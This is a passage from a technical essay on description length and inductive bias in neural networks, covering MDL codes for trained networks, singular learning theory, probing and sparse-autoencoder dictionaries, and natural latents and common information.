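Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases...* (2023) that real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and that many different networks share a preference for such data. In their experiments, convolutional networks designed for images could also compress data sets from unrelated fields, and language models assigned higher probability to low-complexity sequences, even with random parameters. Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) builds on this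 and recommends very flexible models with a mild preference for simple solutions, instead of models that can express only a few functions.

The results with random parameters are the most useful, because a trained language model may have learned its preference from its training text. They show that architectures favor some sequences over others and that many disfavor noise. But they compare data with an obvious pattern to data with none, and almost any sensible description language would give the patterned data a shorter description.

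Two architectures can also find different patterns in the same data even when they compress it about equally well, as two methods did with the high-school friendships. To show that two architectures share a description language, one would have to compare the probabilities they give to different patterned functions, such as 0011 and 1001, or parity and majority.

Ebtekar and colleagues give another reason to ask for such a comparison. Every probability distribution defines a code, so we can read any distribution as a preference for simplicity. "This architecture favours simple functions" is therefore an empirical claim only if someone chose the measure of simplicity without looking at the architecture. Mingard and colleagues did this with their Lempel-Ziv measure, and found the same broad contrast between the two settings of σ_w when they used the length of a logical formula instead. Such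 measures can broadly agree but still disagree about particular functions, as the example of 1001 shows.

Ebtekar and colleagues (2026) are still optimistic about the larger idea. They observe that the leading types of model are moving towards general-purpose computation, and they cite preliminary evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor. If so, differences between architectures might shrink to something like the additive constant between universal machines, though that constant could still be large compared with the data for a given task.

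For small networks, we can calculate how much the architecture changes a function's code length. Suppose a function has probability 10^(-3) under architecture A and 10^(-8) under architecture B. Its code lengths are about 10 and 27 bits, so the regret bound for a Bayesian learner is 17 bits weaker with B. With only 20 labels, each of which provides at most one bit, this difference could determine what the learner predicts.

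### Measuring the code length of a trained network

MNIST has 60,000 training images, each labelled with one of ten digits. Sending the labels without any model takes 60,000 × log2 10, or about 199,000 bits. A modest network with 100,000 parameters, stored at 32 bits each, takes 3.2 million bits, about 16 times as many as the labels it is meant to compress.

The count is unfair because most parameters don't need 32 bits. A variational code allows for this by sending each parameter only roughly. The sender chooses a range of acceptable values for the parameters, expressed as a distribution β, and sender and receiver agree on a prior α in advance. The expected length is

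KL(β‖α) + average over β of [-log2 p_θ(labels)]

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures in bits how much more specific β is than α. For instance, if α is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1, and β is a bell curve with the same centre and standard deviation 1/8, encoding the parameter takes about 2.3 bits. A network that works over a wide range of parameter values therefore has a short code.

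A prequential code sends no parameters, because the receiver trains the same network on the labels that have already arrived. Suppose the first 1,000 labels take 3.32 bits each, the next 9,000 take 0.5 bits each and the last 50,000 take 0.1 bits each. The total is about 12,800 bits, or 6 percent of the roughly 199,000 bits that all 60,000 labels would take at 3.32 bits each.

Blier and Ollivier compared these codes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). The prequential codes were much shorter than the variational ones, even though the variational method trains a network specifically to minimize the variational code length. One likely reason is that the usual variational code gives each parameter a separate range, so it can't make use of cases where one parameter may vary widely as long as another varies with it.

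Their networks are small by 2026 standards, but the result is still a reason to be wary of quoting a single description length for a network. A variational code may be long only because it is inefficient. A prequential code doesn't count the final parameters, and its length depends on the training procedure and the order of the examples. Comparisons between networks need the same kind of code. If that code is prequential, they also need the same order of examples and a full description of the training procedure.

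The result also complicates the idea of extracting a model from the shortest description. The shortest of these codes uses a series of networks, each trained on more labels than the last, and no part of the message describes the final one. The code length is evidence that the training procedure found a pattern, but not that the final network's internal parts are the shortest way to express it.

If a network is small enough, random sampling gives a more direct measure of the labels' code length. P(S) is the share of random parameter settings that get every training label right, and -log2 P(S) is the code length of the labels under a Bayesian mixture over all the network's functions. Mingard and colleagues use P(S) to bound the error rate on new data at roughly ln(1/P(S))/m for m training examples. If one setting in 100 million fits 100 labels, the labels take 27 bits and the error rate should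 be below about 18 percent, ignoring a small allowance for an unlucky training set. For a large network, P(S) is far too small to measure this way.

### Counting parameters that don't matter

For the network with 100,000 parameters and 60,000 images, the earlier formula for the number of bits needed to encode k parameters, (k/2) log2 n, would give about 794,000 bits, several times the length of the uncompressed labels. The formula applies only when changing any parameter changes the predictions, but in a neural network one can often change several parameters together without changing the function at all.

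Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers models of this kind. In this theory, the share of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the best possible falls roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. It equals k/2 for a well-behaved model with k parameters, but can be much smaller for a neural network. The leading term in the code length for n data points becomes λ log2 n.

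Two toy models show the difference. Each has two parameters, a and b, which lie between -1 and 1, and in both models the lowest possible loss is zero. In the first model, the loss is a² + b², so both parameters have to be close to zero for the loss to be small. In the second, the loss is (ab)², so it is enough for one of them to be close to zero.

| Loss | λ | Share of settings with loss below 0.0001 | Bits to specify such a setting |
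|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 0.008% | 13.6 |
| (ab)² | 1/2 | 5.6% | 4.2 |

This is the same idea as P(f), except that it counts parameters whose predictions are close to the best instead of those that compute exactly one function. Because λ describes the neighbourhood of one trained network, researchers can estimate it by making small random changes to that network's parameters, without having to find a good network by random sampling.

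Urdshals, Lau, Hoogland and colleagues combined this with MDL in *Compressibility Measures Complexity: Minimum Description Length Meets Singular Learning Theory* (2025). They estimated the coefficient for Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and compared it with how far they could compress the models, for example by storing each parameter in fewer bits. The two were closely related, in some cases almost linearly. This is evidence that the coefficient measures something about real networks that a parameter count doesn't. However, a correlation within one family of transformers doesn't show that code lengths are comparable between architectures.

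The coefficient λ does remove one arbitrary choice, because it stays the same when the parameters are smoothly relabelled, for example by using a + b and a - b in place of a and b. It can still change with the architecture. The two toy models have the same number of parameters and can make the same best prediction, but specifying that prediction to the same accuracy takes about 14 bits in one and 4 in the other.

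## Choosing interpretability probes and feature dictionaries by description length

To learn what a network's internal activity represents, researchers need more than the code length of the whole network. They record its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. They may then train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. Or they may build a feature dictionary, which breaks the activations into parts without needing a property chosen in advance. Either method can give several answers for the same network, and some researchers have proposed using description length to choose among those answers.

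### Why a probe's accuracy can mislead

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed by memorizing the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) test for this by giving every word a random tag, such as tagging "dog" as a preposition wherever it appears. The network never learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones its selectivity.

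Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a code length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message must also convey the probe, directly or indirectly, so memorizing thousands of arbitrary tags lengthens the message. They compute the code length with both a variational code and a prequential code.

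Their main tests used ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its layer 0 represents each word without context, and layers 1 and 2 add information from the rest of the sentence. The table gives the variational code lengths for about 950,000 part-of-speech labels, in thousands of bits:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
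| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones. This is possible because a word's random tag is the same wherever it occurs, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The code lengths are shorter for real tags, as expected. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need, leaving 33 to 75 in each hidden layer for real tags and 137 to 481 for random tags.

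Voita and Titov also replaced all the weights above layer 0 with random ones. When probes labelled phrases at layer 1, accuracy was 86.4 percent with the trained network and 77.6 percent with the untrained one. The prequential code was 570,000 bits long for the trained network and 1,081,000 bits long for the untrained one. Even the untrained layer was better than layer 0, because random weights still mix in some information from neighbouring words.

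They report that the two codes agree and that the results hardly depend on the probe's settings. This is right for the comparison between real and random tags. At layer 0, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of the ten settings they tried, while code length ordered them correctly in all ten.

When the codelengths are closer, the result can depend on which code is used. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 needed 56,800 bits with the trained network and 54,300 with the untrained one, which suggests that training made this layer slightly worse. The prequential code needed 55,000 and 65,000, which suggests that training improved it. The codes also disagree, by small margins, about whether layer 1 or layer 2 is better for recognizing names. I would therefore trust a difference of 100,000 bits in these experiments much more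 than one of 2,000.

### The family of probes is the description language

All ten settings used networks with one or two hidden layers, so Voita and Titov tested only small changes to the description language. A larger change can reverse the answer. Suppose one network stores two numbers for each word, u and v, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Another network stores u and w, where w = uv. Since v = uw, we can compute either pair from the other.

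A linear probe works like a single unit of a neural network, with a probability as its output. With enough data, it needs the following number of bits per label:

| Property | Network that stores u and v | Network that stores u and w |
|---|---|---|
| v is 1 | Almost 0 | 1 |
| u and v are equal | 1 | Almost 0 |

Someone who uses linear probes will conclude that only the second network represents whether u and v are equal. A probe that can also multiply two stored numbers would find both properties in both networks. As with green and grue, each property has a short description in one network and a longer one in the other.

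Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question the purpose of probing. Their main example is BERT, a language model whose activations for a word depend on the whole sentence. Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would measure a property of the language, not of BERT.

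"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" argues that researchers measuring information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. The paper compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers. With the most accurate probes, BERT gave more information about parts of speech than fastText in only five of eleven languages. It gave more about grammatical relations in all eleven, but by at most 12 percent.

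They also object to penalizing memorization, since knowing a language involves a lot of it. They compare BERT's activations with a version that has the context removed, instead of randomizing the labels. (*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, also from 2020, argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent if the control is random.) They accept that BERT might make grammatical information easier to extract, but say that nobody has defined ease of extraction well enough.

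Code length includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so it seems a natural definition, but *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) points out that the number of bits depends on the prior over the probe's weights, and that a researcher can "hack" the prior to favour certain probes. In an extreme case, the researcher could centre the prior on a probe already trained on the same labels. Its weights would then take almost no bits to send, just as U_bad needed only one bit to print its million coin tosses.

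Insisting on very simple probes doesn't solve the problem. In the *Pareto Probing* experiments, the simplest probes predicted parts of speech better from word identity alone than from BERT's representations, because a word's identity is the best single clue to its part of speech. *Pareto Probing* proposes plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes. I think this is better than reporting one number, because readers can see where the ranking of two representations reverses. Researchers still have to choose how to measure complexity and which probes to include.

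*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines ease of extraction as the information that a learner with a particular prior can get from a limited number of labelled examples. With very few labels, the learner overfitted to BERT's activations and predicted worse than if it had ignored them. With plenty of English data, ALBERT, a relative of BERT, was the most informative. So anyone who describes a property as easy to extract from a network also has to state the learner and the number of labels.

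The choice of description language also affects control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) queries a language model with a prompt instead of training a separate classifier. This probe scored 74 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggest the opposite.

A control also detects only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when inserted elsewhere. States from early positions work more often, so a probe could succeed from position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

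### Sparse autoencoders as codes

Someone who uses a probe has to know what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features from the activations. Each feature is a direction in activation space. For every token (a word or part of a word), the encoder computes which features are active and how strongly. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to approximate the original activations. Training rewards a close approximation that uses few features per token.

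Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat this as a two-part code. The sender first transmits the active features and their strengths for each token, and then the decoder, which contains the dictionary. Among dictionaries that rebuild the activations equally well, they choose the one with the shortest total description. If L of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, a token takes at most about

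L × (B + log2 D)

bits. For a dictionary of 25,000 features for GPT-2, with 65 active at a time and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is a little unfair, because the dictionary captures only 93 percent of the variance.

Maximum sparsity doesn't give the shortest description either. If a dictionary had one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, only one feature would be active for each text. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would take 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than 1,405. The dictionary itself would also be impossibly large.

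In a test of the criterion on images of handwritten digits, very wide dictionaries learned features that looked like whole digits, and narrow ones learned small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, though a person would also expect to find strokes, and digits are much simpler than language.

### A comparison of two dictionaries

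Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct a layer of 768 activations equally well. The smaller has 16,384 features with 32 active per token, and the larger has 65,536 with 24 active. Each stored value takes 8 bits. The order of the active features doesn't matter, so we can save bits by numbering the possible sets of active features instead of listing each feature. A token then takes log2(D choose L) + 8L bits, where D is the number of features in the dictionary and L is the number active.

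| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to identify the active features | 330 | 305 |
| Bits for their strengths | 256 | 192 |
| Total per token | 586 | 497 |
| Bits to state the dictionary | 101 million | 403 million |

The larger dictionary takes about 302 million more bits to describe but saves 89 bits per token, so its total description is shorter after about 3.4 million tokens. With the simpler code that lists features one by one, each token takes 704 bits with the smaller dictionary and 576 with the larger, so the larger dictionary has the shorter total after about 2.4 million tokens. Researchers often train autoencoders on hundreds of millions of tokens, so they would choose the larger dictionary under either code.

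The crossing point depends on the precision of the strengths, and is 5.3 million tokens with 4 bits per strength and 2 million with 16 bits. With enough tokens, the larger dictionary still gives the shorter total description, because it needs fewer bits both to identify the features and to give their strengths.

The result is less secure if the larger dictionary needs 28 active features instead of 24:

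| Code | Bits per strength | Smaller dictionary, bits per token | Larger dictionary, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbering the sets | 8 | 586 | **574** |
| Numbering the sets | 4 | **458** | 462 |
| Listing the features | 8 | 704 | **672** |
| Listing the features | 4 | 576 | **560** |

With 4 bits per strength, someone who numbers the sets will choose the smaller dictionary however much data there is, while someone who lists the features will choose the larger one after about 19 million tokens. More data can't settle this disagreement, because the choice of code affects how many bits it takes to encode every token as well as the dictionary.

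Ayonrinde and colleagues lower the precision until the reconstruction error reaches a set tolerance. This rule makes the procedure repeatable, but the researcher still has to choose the tolerance.

### Features that split and combine

Larger dictionaries often replace one general feature with several specific ones, an effect known as feature splitting. Training for sparsity encourages this even when the new features add nothing. Suppose two features, A and B, are each active on 10 percent of tokens, independently of each other. A dictionary could replace them with three features, "A without B", "B without A" and "both". This would lower the average number of active features per token from 0.20 to 0.19.

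Choosing the dictionary with the shortest description can prevent this split. If we code each feature separately as on or off, the two original features take 0.938 bits per token and the three new ones take 0.954. But if A and B occur together on 8 percent of tokens, the three new features take only 0.685 bits, so the split gives the shorter description.

This preference comes entirely from coding the features separately. A code for whole combinations would take the same number of bits with either dictionary, because both distinguish the same four cases. Ayonrinde and colleagues favor separate coding because people can't keep track of thousands of interacting features. That is a good reason, but it concerns human readers and doesn't show that the network itself uses A and B separately.

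In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined dictionaries of different sizes for the language models GPT-2 and Gemma 2 to see whether any size gives a complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Of 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Adding features like these usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was missing information.

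A different problem with the larger dictionaries was that some of their features could be split into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany, famous people and words beginning with a capital E. In 73 percent of trials, another language model could use descriptions of a feature's parts to pick that feature out of five. However, the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so they cannot fully replace the original features.

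Their simplest example has three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine combined features, such as "blue square", can do it with one active at a time.

Description length can favour the combined features over the six simpler ones. With 768 activations and 8 bits per number, the three extra directions take 18,432 bits to describe. Each token then takes about 8.7 fewer bits, because it needs one strength instead of two and slightly fewer bits to identify the features. If the combined features reconstruct the activations equally well, their total description is shorter after about 2,100 tokens. Someone who wants colours and shapes as separate concepts needs a description language that allows one colour and one shape at a time, or a reason other than code length to choose the simpler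 features.

### Different seeds and different autoencoders

Even with the size and the code fixed, training can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's initial weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and its decoder weights pointed in nearly the same direction as its partner's.

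Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for a small Pythia model shared 42 percent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30 percent. They also trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, and about 35 percent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so we can't dismiss them all as noise.

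Description length gives little help in choosing between dictionaries with the same number of features and the same number active, because the formula assigns them the same length. Only a difference in reconstruction error could distinguish them.

The low figures don't apply to every autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, with longer training, and with ReLU autoencoders, an older type. Pairing features one to one can also underestimate agreement. If one dictionary has separate features for colours and shapes and the other has a feature for each coloured shape, few features will match, even though a short rule connects the two dictionaries.

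*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why the type of autoencoder matters. In a ReLU autoencoder, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. A single feature can therefore capture a concept that a flat boundary separates from the others, but not one that occupies only the middle range of a direction, because one boundary can't exclude both ends.

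A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for every input. It can separate concepts that lie at different angles, but it assumes that each concept needs the same number of dimensions. Some concepts seem to need only one, such as whether a statement is true, while language models can represent the days of the week as a circle, which needs two. Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder that doesn't require concepts to lie at different angles or to have the same number of dimensions, and they report that it found concepts the other types missed. They conclude that no single type is best for all data, because each assumes something about how the network arranges its concepts.

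These types still share the assumption that concepts are directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts dictionaries of directions with dictionaries of points. For the circle of weekdays, the first would use directions that span the circle's plane, and the second would use points along the circle. Both could rebuild the same activations, but a researcher would get different lists of parts.

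### Describing the weights instead of the activations

Another approach is to break up the network's weights, since these determine what it computes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for components that add up to the original weights. It aims to minimize the description length of the components the network uses for each input.

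The method first uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input. It then trains the few most important components to reproduce the network's output on their own. It also penalizes components that are more complicated than necessary, measuring complexity by the rank of their weight matrices.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of matrices, each the product of one column and one row, that add up to it. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but one of rank 1 can be described with only 1,536 numbers, so low rank is a form of short description.

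It is short in one particular language, though. A layer that copies its input unchanged has the highest possible rank, 768, even though "copy the input" is a short instruction in almost any programming language. The method may well find components that correspond more closely to the network's computations than a dictionary of activations does. But anyone claiming that these components are the network's real mechanisms would also have to justify measuring complexity by rank and show that the claim holds under a different way of estimating which components matter.

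### Whether a useful dictionary has to be unique

Leask and colleagues argue that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". I think this defence works for many purposes. If strengthening a feature reliably changes a model's behaviour as its description predicts, the feature is useful even if another dictionary would divide things differently.

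The defence doesn't work when someone needs a complete list. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. If about a third of the features in one dictionary can be missing from eight others trained on the same data, then not finding a deception feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none.

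## Conditions on the data that do not mention code length

Every method so far requires choosing a code, a prior or a family of probes before a description has a length. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) avoids that choice. It gives two conditions, involving only probabilities, under which one learner's concept can be computed from another's.

### The two conditions

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, each model two observables, X1 and X2. An observable can be large, such as everything a camera records in an hour. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every pair of values, but each explains the data with a latent variable, an unobserved variable in the model. Their latent variables may differ, just as rotated factors and Quine's translation manuals could differ without changing any predictions.

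A latent variable Λ mediates between X1 and X2 if they are independent once we know Λ:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

For example, the bias of a coin mediates between two batches of tosses, because once we know the bias, seeing the first batch doesn't help us predict the second.

A variable R is redundant if either observable alone determines it, so R = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bicycle, in which any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows its colour.

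A natural latent satisfies both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions. We can measure it in either region, and once we know it, knowing how the molecules move in one region gives us almost no further information about the other.

Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so each condition has an error, measured in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is the KL divergence between the actual distribution and one in which X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. It equals the average number of bits of information X1 provides about X2 when Λ is already known. The redundancy errors, ε_1 and ε_2, are the conditional entropies H(R|X1) and H(R|X2), the average number of bits still needed to learn R after seeing X1 or X2. These averages depend only on the probabilities, so changing the reference machine doesn't affect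 them.

### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

The main theorem is that if Λ mediates and R is redundant, then R is a function of Λ. In the exact case, suppose that f1(X1) equals some value v with probability p, given a particular value of Λ. Since f2(X2) always equals f1(X1), both equal v with probability p. But X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so this probability must also be p². p = p² only when p is 0 or 1, so each value of Λ allows only one value of R.

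Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams, but we can also get it from two inequalities. The uncertainty about R given Λ consists of a part that seeing X1 would remove and a part that would remain:

H(R|Λ) = I(R; X1|Λ) + H(R|X1, Λ)

Here I(R; X1|Λ) is the information that R and X1 share once Λ is known. The last term is at most ε_1. The term before it is at most I(X1; X2|Λ) + H(R|X2), which is at most ε_med + ε_2. So

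H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε_1 + ε_2

Natural latents are therefore unique up to relabelling. If Alice and Bob each use a natural latent, both latents are mediators and both are redundant, so each determines the other. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable.

Even when only Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's as long as his latent mediates. His may also contain much that hers doesn't.

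Conversely, a mediator carries this guarantee only if it is natural. X1 itself mediates between X1 and X2, because someone who knows X1 can't learn anything more about X2 by looking at X1 again. X2 does too, by the same argument, so Bob could use either as his latent. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so each observable alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. Without the assumption that her latent mediates, Alice could use a constant, which is trivially a function of everything.

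The converse concerns a guarantee that holds for every latent Bob might use, so Alice's concept may still translate into the one he actually uses. For example, the two accounts of the test scores convert easily into each other, although no single test score determines any of the factors.

The theorem also guarantees only that a rule for translating one latent into the other exists, whereas structural agreement as defined so far requires a short rule. If Bob's latent is an encrypted copy of Alice's, as in Wentworth's example of the encrypted system, it still determines hers, but not by a short rule. Testing for structural agreement therefore still depends on code length.

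### A shared bit, with and without noise

Let S be a fair coin toss, and let N1 and N2 each be ten further random bits, all independent. The observables are X1 = (S, N1) and X2 = (S, N2). S is an exact natural latent because we can read it off either observable, and the two observables are independent given S. If Alice uses S as her latent and Bob uses all 11 bits of X1 as his, Bob can recover S from his latent, but Alice can't recover N1 from hers.

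Now suppose the copy of S in X2 is flipped with probability 0.01. Alice keeps the copy in X1 as her latent. It still mediates exactly, and X1 still determines it. Someone who sees only X2 lacks

−0.01 log2 0.01 − 0.99 log2 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bit

The errors add up to 0.08 bit, so any exact mediator that Bob uses leaves at most that much uncertainty about Alice's bit. If he uses the flipped copy, the uncertainty is exactly 0.08 bit, so the bound can't be improved in this case.

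Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, while the second leaves an average of 0.058 bit of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Most of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6 percent of coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, for which the median is close to equally likely to be heads or tails.

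Wentworth and Lorell apply the larger redundancy error to both batches and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bit. Keeping the two errors separate, as in the formula above, lowers this figure to 0.058 bit.

This illustrates the theorem well, but neither variable is a very good natural latent. The median doesn't mediate, because if we know only that heads were the majority in both batches, finding 900 heads in the first still makes about 900 likely in the second. The bias does mediate, but 1,000 tosses give only a rough estimate of it, and because it is an exact real number, its conditional entropy given those tosses is infinite. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one batch, but leaves some of the correlation between the batches unexplained.

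### When two variables share information but no natural latent

Mutual information is the average number of bits we learn about one quantity by observing another. For two quantities that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.5, it is ½ log2(1/(1 − 0.25)), or about 0.21 bit, but no variable contains exactly those 0.21 bits.

Information theorists found the reason in the 1970s, when they defined common information in two different ways. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner looked for the largest variable that two people could each compute from their own observation and be certain to agree on, which this report calls the largest redundant variable. Suppose X1 and X2 are numbers from 1 to 4, and X1 is 1 or 2 exactly when X2 is. The possible pairs then form two blocks in a table of joint probabilities, and each person can tell from their own number which block the pair is in. But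 if the pair (2, 3) also becomes possible, even with a probability of one in a billion, it connects the blocks and no common variable remains.

*A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) explains that this common information is zero unless the table has such blocks, and that it equals the mutual information only if the variables are independent within each block. Two normal variables with correlation 0.5 have no blocks, since any range of values of one can occur with any range of the other. The monograph *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) confirms that the common information is zero both for these variables and for a bit and its noisy copy.

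Aaron Wyner took the opposite approach in 1975 and looked for the simplest mediator. His common information is the smallest amount of information that any exact mediator has about the pair. For normal variables with correlation ρ between 0 and 1, it is ½ log2((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which *Wyner's Common Information* (2013) derives along with an extension to more than two variables. The table applies this formula and the one for noisy bits in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019):

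| Pair | Gács-Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bit in both | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Copy flipped 1% of the time | 0 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Copy flipped 10% of the time | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Normal variables, correlation 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

Mutual information always lies between the other two. De Andrade showed in *Mutual Information Bounds for Lossy Common Information* (2025) that the same ordering holds when a code only has to reproduce the data approximately.

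*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post from June 2026, connects these results to natural latents. An exact natural latent has to be both a common variable and a mediator, so it exists only when all three quantities are equal. One percent of noise is enough to break the equality, because the Gács-Körner quantity drops from 1 to 0 while the other two barely change. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes more generally that Wyner's quantity is a continuous function of the probabilities and Gács and Körner's isn't.

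### How close an approximation can come

For two normal variables, the simplest mediator is a third normal variable W. With correlation 0.5, each observable is an equal mix of W and its own independent noise. W explains all of the correlation, but either observable alone gives only a rough estimate of W.

The sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, calculates the best possible trade-off between the two errors. It measures redundancy more leniently than Wentworth and Lorell do, by how much the second observable adds to what the first shows about the latent. Randomness in the latent that neither observable could reveal doesn't count. For any pair of observables, the two redundancy errors then add up to

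information in the latent about the pair − mutual information + mediation error

With correlation 0.5 and exact mediation, the two redundancy errors add up to at least 0.58 bit, so the larger one is at least 0.29 bit, more than the 0.21 bit that the variables share. If we allow some mediation error, all three errors can be as low as about 0.09 bit, still a large part of 0.21. With correlation 0.99, the variables share 2.8 bits, and the errors can all be about 0.21 bit. An approximate latent can therefore be useful for strongly correlated variables but has little benefit for weakly correlated ones.

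These lenient errors don't give the theorem's full guarantee, because W contains randomness that the observables don't determine. Wentworth and Lorell once thought they had proved that whenever such a random latent is approximately natural, some deterministic latent is nearly as good. After finding a fatal flaw, they withdrew the proof in the post that announced their paper, also called *Natural Latents*, and they list the problem as open.

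### What someone still has to choose

Natural latents have one clear advantage over shortest descriptions. We can rename the values of X1 by any one-to-one rule, and those of X2 by another, without creating or destroying a natural latent. For instance, if X1 is the first ten bits of a sequence and X2 is the rest, flipping every bit after the tenth does not change the natural latents. The same flip reversed which sequence was simpler on the "gruesome" machine.

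The division into observables does matter, however. If the four pieces of the noiseless example are divided so that one observable holds both copies of S and the other holds both blocks of noise, the observables are independent. Their natural latent is then a constant, which contains nothing of S. The size of the pieces matters too. A single toss gives little information about a coin's bias, but 500 tosses give a good estimate. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two halves, because their error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows. They assume that Alice and Bob can agree on a division, usually one that separates parts of the world in space or time. For the gas, many such divisions lead to the same temperature. A latent that stays the same under many reasonable divisions is a better candidate for a fact about the world than one that depends on a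 single division.

Alice and Bob also have to agree on the distribution, and approximate agreement may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^(-50). The whole message is a natural latent for Alice, with an error of about a billionth of a bit, and a constant is equally good for Bob. Their latents differ by a million bits, although the KL divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction.

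Alice and Bob arguably don't agree in any ordinary sense, since they expect completely different outputs, and one use of the channel would show who is right. The example is therefore less worrying for learners who have seen plenty of the same data. Before the data arrive, though, a change of reference machine can easily cause a 50-bit difference. The post proposes limiting this problem by building latents through resampling each observable given the others, but its bound is weak when there are many observables.

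Finally, someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. An error of 0.08 bits is small for a concept that carries one bit but large for one that carries 0.2 bits. The error is also an average, so a latent with a tiny error can still fail badly in rare cases, which may be the ones that matter.

### Objections

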